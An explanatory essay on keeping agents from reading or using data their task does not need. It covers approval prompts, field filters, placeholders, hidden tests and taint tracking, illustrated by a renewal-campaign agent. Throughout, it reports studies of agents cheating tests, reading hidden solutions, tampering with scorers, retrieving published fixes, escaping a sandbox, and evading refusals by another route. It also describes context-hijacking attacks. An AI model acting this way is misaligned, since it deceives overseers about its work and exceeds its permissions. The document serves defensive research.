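Suppose the manager has told the agent to email list-price offers to 50 customers, and the agent asks for their payment histories "to personalise offers". If the prompt contains only that phrase and an Approve button, the manager has little reason to refuse, because personalised offers sound like good service and may well raise the renewal rate.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what a prompt should contain. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

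| What the prompt showed | Approved requests that broke the restriction | Approved legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. Reviewers took a median of 33 seconds to judge the fullest prompt, compared with 16 for the short description. They may be less alert in real use, where far fewer than half of requests are likely to break a rule.

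For the renewal agent, a prompt with the right facts would make the two requests look quite different:

| What the approver sees | Catalogue of current plans | Payment histories |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's instruction | Email a renewal offer at list price to these 50 customers | The same |
| The step that failed | The thirty-first customer's plan no longer exists | None |
| The data requested | Names and prices of current plans | Every late or failed payment by 50 customers |
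| What approval would allow | An offer for a plan the customer can buy | Offers that depend on who is short of money |

As Parkinson and colleagues recommend, these facts should come from the program that controls access, not from the agent's explanation. The second row gives the approver the clearest reason to refuse, because the agent can write all 50 offers without the payment histories. If the task were to raise renewals, the approver would need a company rule to justify refusing, such as a ban on using payment problems in marketing.

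The manager may also be the wrong person to ask, because a higher renewal rate makes the manager look good too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends removing productivity targets that discourage careful review, and planting known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them. The company could send these requests to whoever is responsible for customer data, and occasionally include a fake request for disability notes as a test.

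Refusing a request may not be enough to enforce a limit. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the intended limit. After being refused the payment histories, the renewal agent could ask for support transcripts, in which some customers explain why they missed a payment. The approver would need to see the earlier refusal beside the new request to recognise that the agent was still seeking the same information.

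## Removing or masking fields before the model reads them

A filter between the database and the agent can remove unneeded fields from every record, so an approver doesn't have to catch each request for them. The renewal agent then receives four of the 12 fields, whatever it requests. Someone still has to decide which fields the filter lets through, and those fields may partly reveal the removed ones.

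### Whether a flow of information suits its setting

Many of these filters draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which it occurs, so information is not simply private or public. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) lists five parts of a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information moves). Changing one part can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

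| Part of the flow | Collecting a debt | Choosing a renewal offer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The payment system | The customer database |
| Recipient | The billing team | The renewal agent |
| Subject | The customer | The customer |
| Type of information | Late and failed payments | Late and failed payments |
| Transmission principle | Use it to recover money owed | Use it to raise renewals |

A customer would probably expect the first flow and object to the second, although the information is identical.

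To turn the theory into a rule a program can apply, designers usually hold the task fixed and ask whether the recipient should have each field for that task. In practice, they tend to ask only whether the recipient needs the field. Like task permissions, this shortcut fails when the task is to raise renewals. The full theory could still exclude the payment history, because its norms come from what customers expect, not from what helps the score.

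### A view in the database

The simplest filter involves no language model. A database view is a stored query that behaves like a table but returns only chosen rows and columns. For the renewal campaign, an engineer could write:

```sql
CREATE VIEW renewal_offers AS
SELECT customer_number, plan, renewal_date, list_price
FROM customers
WHERE customer_number IN
  (SELECT customer_number FROM campaign_customers);
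```

The engineer then gives the agent's account read access to the view and revokes its access to the underlying table. If the agent queries the view for payment failures, the database returns an error because the view has no such column. The agent can now read 200 values, down from the 240,000 that the `customers:read` scope allowed. The database enforces this rule whatever the agent's motive, and a reviewer can check it by reading four column names.

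But someone has to write a view for each kind of task, and a view can only separate data that is already in different columns. If staff type renewal arrangements and health problems into the same notes column, the view must expose both or neither.

### Letting a second model choose the fields

Nobody can write a view for every errand that a personal assistant might run. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, gave the choice of fields to a language model instead. Their agent has a profile of its user and talks to an outside party, such as a restaurant:

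1. The user states the task and a privacy directive, which is a general rule about sharing.
2. Before any contact with the restaurant, a model called the minimiser goes through the profile and judges whether each field is appropriate to reveal for that task.
3. The minimiser copies the permitted fields into a smaller profile.
4. A second model talks to the restaurant with only the smaller profile in its context.
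5. If the restaurant asks for something that is missing, the system passes the request to the user, who can approve that field.

The order matters because the restaurant's messages never reach the minimiser. Bagdasarian and colleagues designed it to stop context hijacking, in which an outsider invents circumstances that would justify sharing. In one of their tests, the outsider claimed that aliens had invaded and told the agent to reveal the user's age to save the Earth.

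They tested the design on invented profiles and counted how often an agent withheld data that the task did not justify sharing, and how often it shared data that the task did justify sharing.

| Model and design | Withheld private data, ordinary questions | Withheld private data, under attack | Supplied appropriate data, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra alone | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.9% |
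| Gemini Ultra with minimiser | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4 alone | 93.8% | 31.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 with minimiser | 97.0% | 86.8% | 78.9% |

Newer models have replaced these, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The reason for the improvement still applies, since an outsider cannot persuade a model to reveal data it does not have. Gemini Ultra lost about ten points of appropriate data, and that figure may understate the loss, because Gemini Ultra also produced the labels that defined what was appropriate.

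The same separation helps with the renewal agent, because the minimiser isn't scored on renewals and so gains nothing by passing on a payment history. The weak point is the fifth step, which would let the renewal agent ask the manager for that history.

### Scoring each element of a page

AirGapAgent filters a tidy list of fields, but an agent that works in a browser receives whole pages. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, filter the accessibility tree, a structured outline of a page that browsers provide for screen readers and that many agents also use. Their filter runs on the user's own computer:

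1. It takes the page's accessibility tree and the task description.
2. A small trained model gives each element two scores from 0 to 10. Sensitivity is the harm that disclosure could do, whatever the task. Necessity is how much this task depends on the element.
3. A fixed rule removes the element, replaces its value with a placeholder, or keeps it.
4. The filter sends the reduced tree to the remote model that runs the agent.

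With the thresholds that Yu and colleagues chose, the rule would treat a customer page like this. The scores are illustrative.

| Element | Necessity | Sensitivity | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability note | 0 | 9 | Necessity below 1 | Removed |
| Customer's email address | 10 | 7 | Necessity at least 1, sensitivity at least 5 | Address replaced with a placeholder |
| Renewal date | 10 | 2 | Necessity at least 1, sensitivity below 5 | Kept |

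During training, a mistake about necessity counts for more when the element is sensitive and unneeded. If s is the true sensitivity, n the true necessity and λ a constant that the designer sets, the weight on the mistake is:

1 + λ × (s ÷ 10) × (1 − n ÷ 10)

With λ set to 1, a mistake about the disability note has a weight of 1.9, and a mistake about the renewal date has a weight of 1.

Yu and colleagues tested the filter on 662 page-task pairs, using shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages to which they had added items such as login codes. They measured leakage as the total unneeded text sent to the remote model, weighted by sensitivity. The filter leaked 10.1% as much as sending the whole page. A version that ranked elements by necessity alone leaked 20.3%. General-purpose language models that scored the elements from written instructions leaked 19.4% to 31.2%, and the largest leaked the most.

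The filter kept only about 12% of each page's elements, but these included 94.9% of the elements the task depended on and 99.3% of the necessary buttons and input boxes. The latter figure fell to 96.5% when the researchers removed sensitive elements instead of masking them with placeholders.

These results measure how many necessary elements survived, not how many tasks the agent completed. One missing line can make an agent fail, so losing 5% of the necessary elements could cause few failed tasks or many. The losses were largest on tasks that involve looking up information, where 91.6% of the necessary elements survived.

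### Placeholders for values the model only has to pass on

Some values have to reach another system without the model ever needing to know them. Anthropic describes a way to handle these in its guide to code execution with the Model Context Protocol, where an agent writes programs that call its tools. In the guide's example, the agent copies customer contacts from a spreadsheet into Salesforce, a sales database:

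1. The agent writes a program that reads the spreadsheet and updates Salesforce.
2. The protocol client intercepts the rows and replaces personal data with tokens such as `[EMAIL_1]`.
3. The model sees only the tokens and can use them in its next tool call.
4. As that call leaves for Salesforce, the client looks up each token and restores the real value.

This approach resembles the secret brokers that keep login keys out of an agent's workspace, but it protects customer data. Other designs hide whole tool results from the acting model by giving it variables in their place. For a list-price campaign, the renewal agent could write one message with tokens for the plan, date and price, and the client could fill them in 50 times.

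The same guide recommends letting the agent's program filter data before printing it, so that the model sees five rows of a spreadsheet instead of 10,000. That saves money, but it does not stop the agent from reading the other rows, because the agent writes the program and can make it print them. The token replacement is more robust because the client performs it outside the agent's control. Running code written by an agent also requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which a company can avoid by using ordinary tool calls.

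Placeholders can confuse the model. *SlotGuard* (2026) warns that agents may mistake them for missing values, or copy them into commands and web addresses where they break the expected format. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) therefore uses realistic stand-ins, such as a false phone number. In tests that included 10,000 documents, the system detected 97.9% of the personal details, protected 95.2% of those it detected, and restored 99.9% exactly. Together, the first two rates imply that about 7% of the details were left unprotected.

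The larger problem for metric-driven overreach is that most masking tools search for names, addresses and other identifiers. A renewal agent that reads that `[NAME_1]` has missed three payments can't see who the customer is, but it still has everything it needs to choose an offer. To prevent that use, the filter has to remove the information about missed payments.

### What agents do with data a task does not need

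*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) measured what web agents disclose when no one is attacking them. It gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, Reddit and GitLab. Each task came with a document, such as a chat or an email thread, that mixed useful details with irrelevant private ones. In one task, the agent had to comment on a colleague's code after reading a conversation that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence.

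The GPT-4o agent leaked irrelevant private details in more than a third of tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked them in 9.8%. The researchers tried three protections on GPT-4o, two of which were filters:

| Protection for the GPT-4o agent | Tasks with a leak | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 45.5% |
| A second model filters the document first | 14.2% | 42.7% |
| A model checks the agent's output for leaks | 14.6% | 41.5% |
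| Privacy instructions with worked examples | 8.5% | 41.5% |

Zharmagambetov and colleagues considered both filters unsatisfactory, although filtering the document first more than halved the leaks and caused slightly fewer failed tasks than the instructions did. The instructions were easier for agents to follow in the test than they would be in the renewal campaign, because no agent in the test gained anything by using the private details.

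A model's answers about privacy also predicted its behaviour poorly. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly whether sharing a detail was acceptable, it gave the protective answer 91.5% of the time, but it protected the details in only 63.8% of actual runs.

AgentDAM checks the text an agent sends, so it misses data that an agent reads and uses without disclosing. Two other benchmarks examine what agents read. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) checks each tool call for data beyond the minimum that reviewers set for the task, then asks the agent a follow-up question to see whether it will reveal a sensitive item left in its context. *PrivacySkills* (2026) tests whether privacy guidance leads agents to choose less sensitive sources.

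For *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) built 265 workplace scenarios in which every task can be solved without inappropriate information. An agent gathers facts, writes a summary, and then makes a decision from the summary alone. The researchers told each agent to prioritise privacy, gave it all the data, and measured the share of inappropriate facts that reached the summary in at least one of three runs. The share was 19.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 40.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 49.5% for Kimi K2.5.

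For GPT-5.6 Sol, they also separated the inappropriate facts by type:

| Type of inappropriate fact | Share that reached the summary |
|---|---|
| Seems relevant, but the decision rules exclude it | 42.9% |
| Private detail attached to a needed fact | 35.7% |
| Personal information unrelated to the task | 0.2% |

The model reliably left out facts that were clearly irrelevant but often used facts that looked helpful. This is a problem for the renewal campaign, where the payment history looks very helpful. PiSAs does not score its agents on a business metric, so it does not show how much a metric would add to this problem.

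Gupta and colleagues tested two filters modelled on AirGapAgent. Each cut the share of inappropriate facts in the summary to about 6%, compared with 24.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol alone. The share of needed facts also fell, from 97.0% to 74.6% with one filter and 77.9% with the other. Both filters cleaned the summary after the first model had read everything, so they reduced the inappropriate facts that could affect the decision but did not limit what that model read.

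*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey published before PiSAs, found that every benchmark it covered tested only one place where data can leak, such as a database or an agent's memory. PiSAs also tracks shared memory and messages between agents. When the researchers gave agents memory, the agents sent each other fewer inappropriate facts, but more information ended up in stores that the wrong users' agents could open.

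### When the agent goes looking for a missing field

An agent that finds a field missing may try to get the information elsewhere. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on web forms that asked for something the user had not supplied. Some agents searched the user's other records and submitted private information they found. Others made up a value. In a job application, three of the six models invented an email address in every run.

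Instructions did not reliably stop agents from searching outside the permitted sources. Even when the prompt listed those sources and told agents to leave unavailable fields blank, they completed only 30% of tasks, and unauthorised information appeared in 77% of the completed ones. A program that checked every field just before submission removed more than 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering the completion rate further, but the agents had already read the information by then.

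The renewal agent might do the same if its token also gave it access to the billing system, so filtering one source depends on also limiting what the agent's credentials let it read from the others.

### Deciding what a task needs, and getting it wrong

Every filter except a fixed view has to infer from a written instruction which data the task requires. Kochar and colleagues call this the semantic boundary problem. They note that data minimisation rules usually depend on a stated purpose, and that companies tend to state purposes broadly, such as "improving services". An instruction to raise renewals is too broad in the same way.

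In AirGapAgent's tests, the share of private data that the agent protected fell from 96.8% to 68.6% when the researchers named only a general area, such as health care or recommendations, instead of the specific task. For film recommendations, the minimiser excluded 94.3% of the private fields when given the task, but only 34.8% when given just the area.

Even a precise task can leave it unclear which fields are appropriate to share. Gemini Ultra labelled holiday preferences as appropriate to share when arranging a job interview, on the grounds that an employer might need to plan shifts. A model looking for a connection between a field and a task can usually find one. The privacy directive offers some protection because it can ban certain uses across the company, so the minimiser does not have to judge them.

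Removing whole fields can also be too crude. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, a scheduler needs to know that an employee is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Giving the model a cleaned version of the fact and a note that the detail was private substantially reduced misuse. This shows what a good filter could achieve, but a real filter would have to produce the clean versions, which the researchers wrote themselves.

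A model used as a filter will sometimes err. In AirGapAgent's larger test, the minimiser let through about 10% of the private fields. At that rate, a filter that judged each renewal record separately would pass about 40 of the 400 unneeded values. The company could instead have the model judge the 12 column names once, then have a person check the 12 decisions and turn them into a view. AirGapAgent assumes that the profile is trustworthy, but customers write part of the support transcripts and could plant instructions in them. A filter that judges only column names would not read those instructions.

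Training might produce better filters. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, trained models to reason about contextual integrity on roughly 700 artificial examples. The models disclosed much less inappropriate information while remaining useful, and the improvement carried over to a separate benchmark with human labels. But when Gupta and colleagues tested a different model trained for the same purpose, it included 76.2% of the inappropriate facts in its summaries, about three times the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. They suspect the model was too small. A company should therefore test a trained filter on its own records. It should not tune the filter on the renewal rate, because that would give the filter the same incentive as the agent.

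### Working out a removed field from the fields that remain

A token for the customer table gives an agent access to whole records, and a label restricts data only after something has read it. Removing a field withholds part of a record before the agent reads it. If the payment history never enters the agent's context, it can influence the agent's choice of offer only through what the remaining fields reveal about it, however much using it would raise the agent's score.

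A model can guess a user's gender from an email address, which often includes a first name. In AirGapAgent's tests under attack, the minimiser had removed gender in 73% of the cases where it was private, but the second model declined to state it in only 39%. The model therefore gave an answer without having the field in about a third of cases, though the scores do not show how often it guessed correctly. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) cautions that revealing combinations of details may remain after a tool has masked every direct identifier. *CAMP* (2026) adds that such details build up over a conversation, so a filter that checks one message at a time can miss them.

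In the renewal campaign, the plan and the renewal date could stand in for the payment history. Suppose, as before, that 30% of customers are in financial distress and that the agent may choose between offers A and B. Of the customers in distress, 60% pay monthly, because they cannot afford a year at once. Only 20% of the others do. The same percentages of each group have a renewal date in the last week of the month, because the company moves the date back after a late payment. If the two signs are independent within each group, 1,000 customers divide like this:

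| Signs in the plan and date | Customers in distress | Other customers | Renewals with offer A | Renewals with offer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 108 | 28 | 41.2 | 78.8 |
| One | 144 | 224 | 185.6 | 198.4 |
| Neither | 48 | 448 | 323.2 | 252.8 |

The agent does best by sending offer B to customers with at least one sign and offer A to the rest. This yields 78.8 + 198.4 + 323.2 = 600.4 renewals, or about 60%. It would get 55% without any information and 67% with the payment history. Removing the payment history therefore eliminates about seven of the 12 percentage points the agent could have gained, and the agent still gains the other five by using the plan and date.

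The agent can do this without considering distress. It only has to notice from earlier campaigns that customers with either sign respond better to offer B, so its log might never mention money. Offer B would still go to 84% of the customers in distress and 36% of the others. Someone with access to the payment histories could discover this by comparing them with the offers sent, but the comparison would not show whether the company had a legitimate reason to treat monthly customers differently.

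Removing only one of the two fields achieves little. An agent that sees the plan but not the date still reaches 59.4%, because the two fields contain much of the same information. The company could instead remove the agent's choice by giving every customer the list price. The plan and date could then affect only the wording of the email.

If the company wants the agent to keep choosing between offers, it can replace both the plan and the date with placeholders that differ in every record, so that the agent cannot see which customers share a plan. The expected renewal rate then returns to 55%, and each email still states the correct plan and date. But the agent would no longer notice that the thirty-first customer's plan has been withdrawn, so the program that fills in the placeholders would have to check each plan against the current catalogue and hold back any offer that nobody can accept.

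## Withholding tests and grading data from the agent

Sometimes the data that would most raise an agent's score is the grading material itself, such as the tests its code must pass or the program that computes its score. Coding tasks make this easy to study because a researcher can hide the tests without changing the task and count how often the agent cheats.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

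In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two coding benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. If the specification implies that a function should return 4 for some input, the altered test might require 5. In another version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The researchers told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a flawed one. An agent could pass only by violating the specification or changing the tests, so the pass rate measured how often agents cheated.

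The more realistic set had 349 tasks per version, based on real bugs in large software projects. In the version with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. All three models date from 2025. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. Agents also redefined what counts as equal, or counted calls so that the same input could produce different answers.

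The researchers then varied what agents could do with the test files:

| Access to the tests | Cheating on the impossible tasks | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | Frequent, by all of these methods | The baseline |
| Read only | No successful edits, but special-casing and other tricks continued | Restored compared with hidden tests |
| Hidden | Close to zero | Lower |

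In the read-only setting, the scoring program undid any edits to the tests. This worked especially well on Opus 4.1, because Claude models cheated mostly by editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, most of which required only read access to the tests.

Limiting what agents could read therefore prevented behaviour that limiting their edits did not. An agent can hardly special-case a test it has never seen, so the near-zero rate does not show that the agents became more honest. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the few remaining passes came from programs that agents had apparently written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests.

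Instructions were less dependable than withholding the tests. A stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on short programming puzzles, but a similar change only reduced it from 66% to 54% on the larger software projects.

### Why hidden tests make honest work harder

Tests also contain information that an honest programmer needs. A user might request a function that calculates a renewal price without specifying its name, while the test uses the name `renewal_price`. An agent that cannot see the test may write a correct function under another name and fail.

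*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) identifies two benefits of visible tests. An agent can use them to detect when a change breaks something that used to work, and to learn the names and conventions that later work depends on. A developer could keep much of these benefits by leaving the existing tests visible, stating the required names in the task, and hiding only the tests that determine the score.

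Researchers disagree about whether reading tests is misconduct. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) does not count it as cheating, because the experiment's rules prohibit only changes to the tests. A company that wants to keep its tests private therefore has to forbid agents from reading them or store them where agents cannot open them.

### Newer models with the answers in reach

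In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured how often newer agents open answers they come across. They added a folder called `admin`, containing the reference solution and the grading tests, to 89 command-line tasks. Software recorded every access to those files. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent accessed them, under four of the five prompts tested.

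| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended shortcuts | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Not every read by an unwarned agent was an attempt to cheat. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not explicitly forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. Reads fell sharply when agents were clearly told not to open the files, which suggests that unclear limits caused many of the earlier reads, at least for models other than Gemini.

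A prohibition still leaves room for interpretation. After being told not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 ran the solution script in one task, reasoning that the rule might cover reading but not running. Withholding the files would have prevented this regardless of how the rule was worded.

Roth and colleagues also ran ImpossibleBench on all of these models except Gemini, but did not repeat the comparison between visible and hidden tests. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks.

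In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain compares open and restricted access on newer models. The study uses SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so an agent may find the published fix online or in the project's version history. Jain had a model audit 731 runs by Opus 4.8 Max. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

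Cursor then withheld the version history until scoring and blocked internet access except to approved package sources. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Some of the decline may have come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix in about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), but its score fell by only 14 points when it could not. It could probably have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

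### Holding back some of the tests

A developer can let an agent see some tests and keep others for later. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, did this with 154 difficult programming problems:

1. They removed a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agent.
2. The agent received the problem, the remaining cases and a program for running them. It could read and edit all of these files.
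3. After the agent finished, the researchers ran its solution on the withheld cases, which they stored in a separate file.

A solution that memorises the visible answers or looks them up in the test file should fail the withheld cases. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, running models from 2025, together produced 14 solutions that passed every visible case but failed at least one withheld case. Seven were clear cheats, three used rules of thumb that did not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

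The method also missed some poor solutions. Three of Claude Code's rules of thumb passed every test because the test cases were not varied enough to expose them. Gabor and colleagues found that language models asked to judge the code detected cheating better, and that the withheld tests added little.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used larger projects and withheld a different kind of test. For a database, the visible tests check each type of query separately, while the withheld tests combine them. Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and withheld scores widened in larger projects. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

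Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not proof of cheating. Weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench, which could also mean they were less able to make the parts of a large program work together.

### Bringing in the grading data at the end

*sudo L7*, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, withholds the full marking scheme until the agent has finished. Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, describe 60 engineering tasks, each with a list of criteria written by an expert. Another model grades the work in the same container (an isolated workspace) that the agent used, so the designers also had to protect against anything the agent might leave behind:

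- While the agent works, it can connect only to the service that runs its model. The project's history contains nothing after the starting point.
- The marking scheme enters the container only after the agent's turn ends. The system stops any programs the agent left running before grading begins.
- The grader ignores instruction files left in the workspace. It sees the agent's changes beside the test results, so it can notice a rewritten test.
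- The system takes the grade directly from the grader's output, because the agent could have altered a saved file.

Most tasks also use the project's own tests as evidence for the grader. The agent can run those tests as it works but can't see the criteria that decide its score. Access to the tests avoids much of the performance loss that ImpossibleBench found when it hid tests from agents.

Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks, also copies its tests in just before running them, according to *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026). But *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that answers also leak through error messages, feedback, shared files, version history, the network, and the model's memory of its training data. Delaying the test files does not stop a model from using an answer it has already memorised.

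Hiding the grading data also does not protect the program that calculates the score. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents built on two small models to improve machine-learning systems. When the agents could edit the scoring program, they tried to in half the runs. Blocking access to the held-out data during training made no difference, because the agents never tried to read it. Scoring with a clean copy of the program kept outside the workspace eliminated successful tampering, but typical runs took about 25% to 31% longer.

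### Agents that look for the hidden measure

An agent may still try to find or predict a measure it cannot see. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists reasoning about hidden tests and the grader among the ways coding agents choose their final changes. During one search in *CoHARL* (2026), an automated system made six proposals for changing the program that runs a coding agent, and a safety check rejected all six because they attempted to restore access to hidden tests. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents under evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their tasks.

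### Applying this to customer records

Suppose the renewal company scores its agent by counting only customers who renew within 30 days of receiving an offer. If the agent can read that rule, it could delay each email until shortly before the renewal date. More renewals would then count towards its score, even if the emails persuaded nobody. The company can withhold the rule and the results table with little downside, because the agent needs neither to write an offer.

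Withholding tests and grading data would not make the payment histories less useful to the agent. It would still know that the company wants renewals, and matching offers to customers' finances would still raise the expected renewal rate from 55% to 67%. Those renewals would be real, whereas a program that memorises its tests passes them without solving the problem.

For the same reason, a hold-out check would not reveal this overreach. Memorised answers fail on new tests, but an agent that uses payment histories does just as well on customers whose results it has never seen. To detect the misuse, the company would have to examine what the agent read or how it chose the offers.

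The company should also be careful about reporting results to the agent while the campaign is running. In ImpossibleBench, letting agents submit several times and telling them which tests had failed raised average cheating from 33% to 38%. If the renewal agent sends its offers in batches and sees who renews after each one, it can learn which plans and dates predict a response, even without the payment histories.

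A system can protect personal data by withholding it until the agent's decision is final, if the agent does not need it earlier. Suppose a disability note asks for letters in large print. The agent could choose the offer and write the text before a separate program reads the note and formats the letter. The note could not then influence the price, just as a marking scheme supplied after the code is written cannot influence the code.

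It is harder to delay the agent's access to the plan and renewal date, because it needs them to write the offer. In the earlier example, they also help it work out who is short of money. Once the agent has read them, withholding the score will not stop it from using them for that.

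## Labels that travel with data: taint tracking and rules checked before each action

After an agent reads a field, a company can still control where the information goes. It can label the field, copy the label onto everything the agent derives from it, and check the label before each tool call. Engineers call this approach information-flow control, and they call the copying of labels taint tracking.

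The method is much older than language models. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace it to a 1976 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. Her model gives every piece of data a security class, orders the classes, and lets information flow only in the directions the order permits.

### Labels, their order and the join

A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data, and the data may go only to them. An integrity label records how far to trust the data's source. The simplest version has two values, trusted and untrusted.

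When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result needs a label at least as restrictive as both original labels. Denning's model uses the least restrictive label that meets this requirement, called the join. For lists of permitted readers, the join is the set of people who appear on both lists. For integrity, the result is untrusted if either source is. A set of labels with an order and joins of this kind is usually called a lattice.

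Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One message, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but is not yet allowed to see them.

| Text | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Priya's email | Alex, Priya |
| Marco's email | Alex, Marco |
| Anything the agent writes after reading both | Alex |

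The last row is the join:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not on the resulting list, so the agent cannot reply to him without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the join would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply automatically.

### The agent loop with labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, add labels to the ordinary agent loop. Suppose that in the renewal campaign, the company's staff and the customer concerned may read each customer's record. The loop then runs like this:

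1. The context starts with the manager's request, which the system treats as trusted and readable by anyone.
2. The agent fetches the first customer's record, and the database tool returns it with the label {staff, customer 1}.
3. The agent program adds the record to the context and joins the two labels. The context's label is now {staff, customer 1}.
4. The model asks to email an offer to customer 1. The program gives this tool call the label of the whole context.
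5. A policy engine, which is ordinary code outside the model, compares the recipient with the label. Customer 1 is on the list, so the email goes out.
6. The agent fetches the second customer's record. The join of {staff, customer 1} and {staff, customer 2} is {staff}, so the policy engine now blocks email to any customer.

The agent has sent one offer and cannot send the other 49, even though none of them would have mentioned another customer. The program cannot reliably determine which parts of the context influenced the model's output, so it treats the output as if all of them did. Joining labels can only add restrictions, so one confidential read limits every later action for as long as the text stays in the context, a problem researchers call label creep.

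The company could avoid it here by starting a fresh context for each customer. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that identifies which inputs influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone, which may justify a looser label. Their own system, FIDES, keeps restricted values out of the context and lets the acting model refer to them by name.

### What the guarantee leaves out

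Costa and colleagues prove that their tracked loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. This property holds if an outsider sees the same results when the same sequence of actions runs on two versions of the company's data that differ only in their confidential parts. Confidential data therefore cannot flow directly into anything the outsider can observe.

The definition takes the sequence of actions as fixed, so it does not cover what an outsider could learn from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the company stores the non-confidential texts of two offers, A and B. The agent reads a customer's payment history and then sends the stored text of offer B, referring to it by name. That text keeps its own unrestrictive label, so a rule that checks only the contents of the email allows it. But if the agent sends offer B only to customers in financial distress, anyone who knows this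 and sees the offer can infer that the recipient is in distress.

A stronger property, non-interference, would cover such choices. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because, in practice, it would prevent the agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading confidential data. Web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system for Android phones, make the same compromise.

This compromise makes sense for a company guarding a confidential document, since a choice between two offers reveals at most one bit of the document. In the renewal campaign, one bit is enough for the misuse, because the agent can use it to choose which offer to send.

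### When the agent itself decides to release data

Labels of this kind do little to limit reading, and every fetch in the loop above succeeds.

A list of who may read a customer's data does not catch the renewal agent misusing that data after reading it, because each offer goes to the customer whose data the agent used. A customer is allowed to read her own disability note. If the agent starts with a fresh context for each customer, an email offering her the full list price passes the strictest confidentiality check, even if the agent chose the price because of the note.

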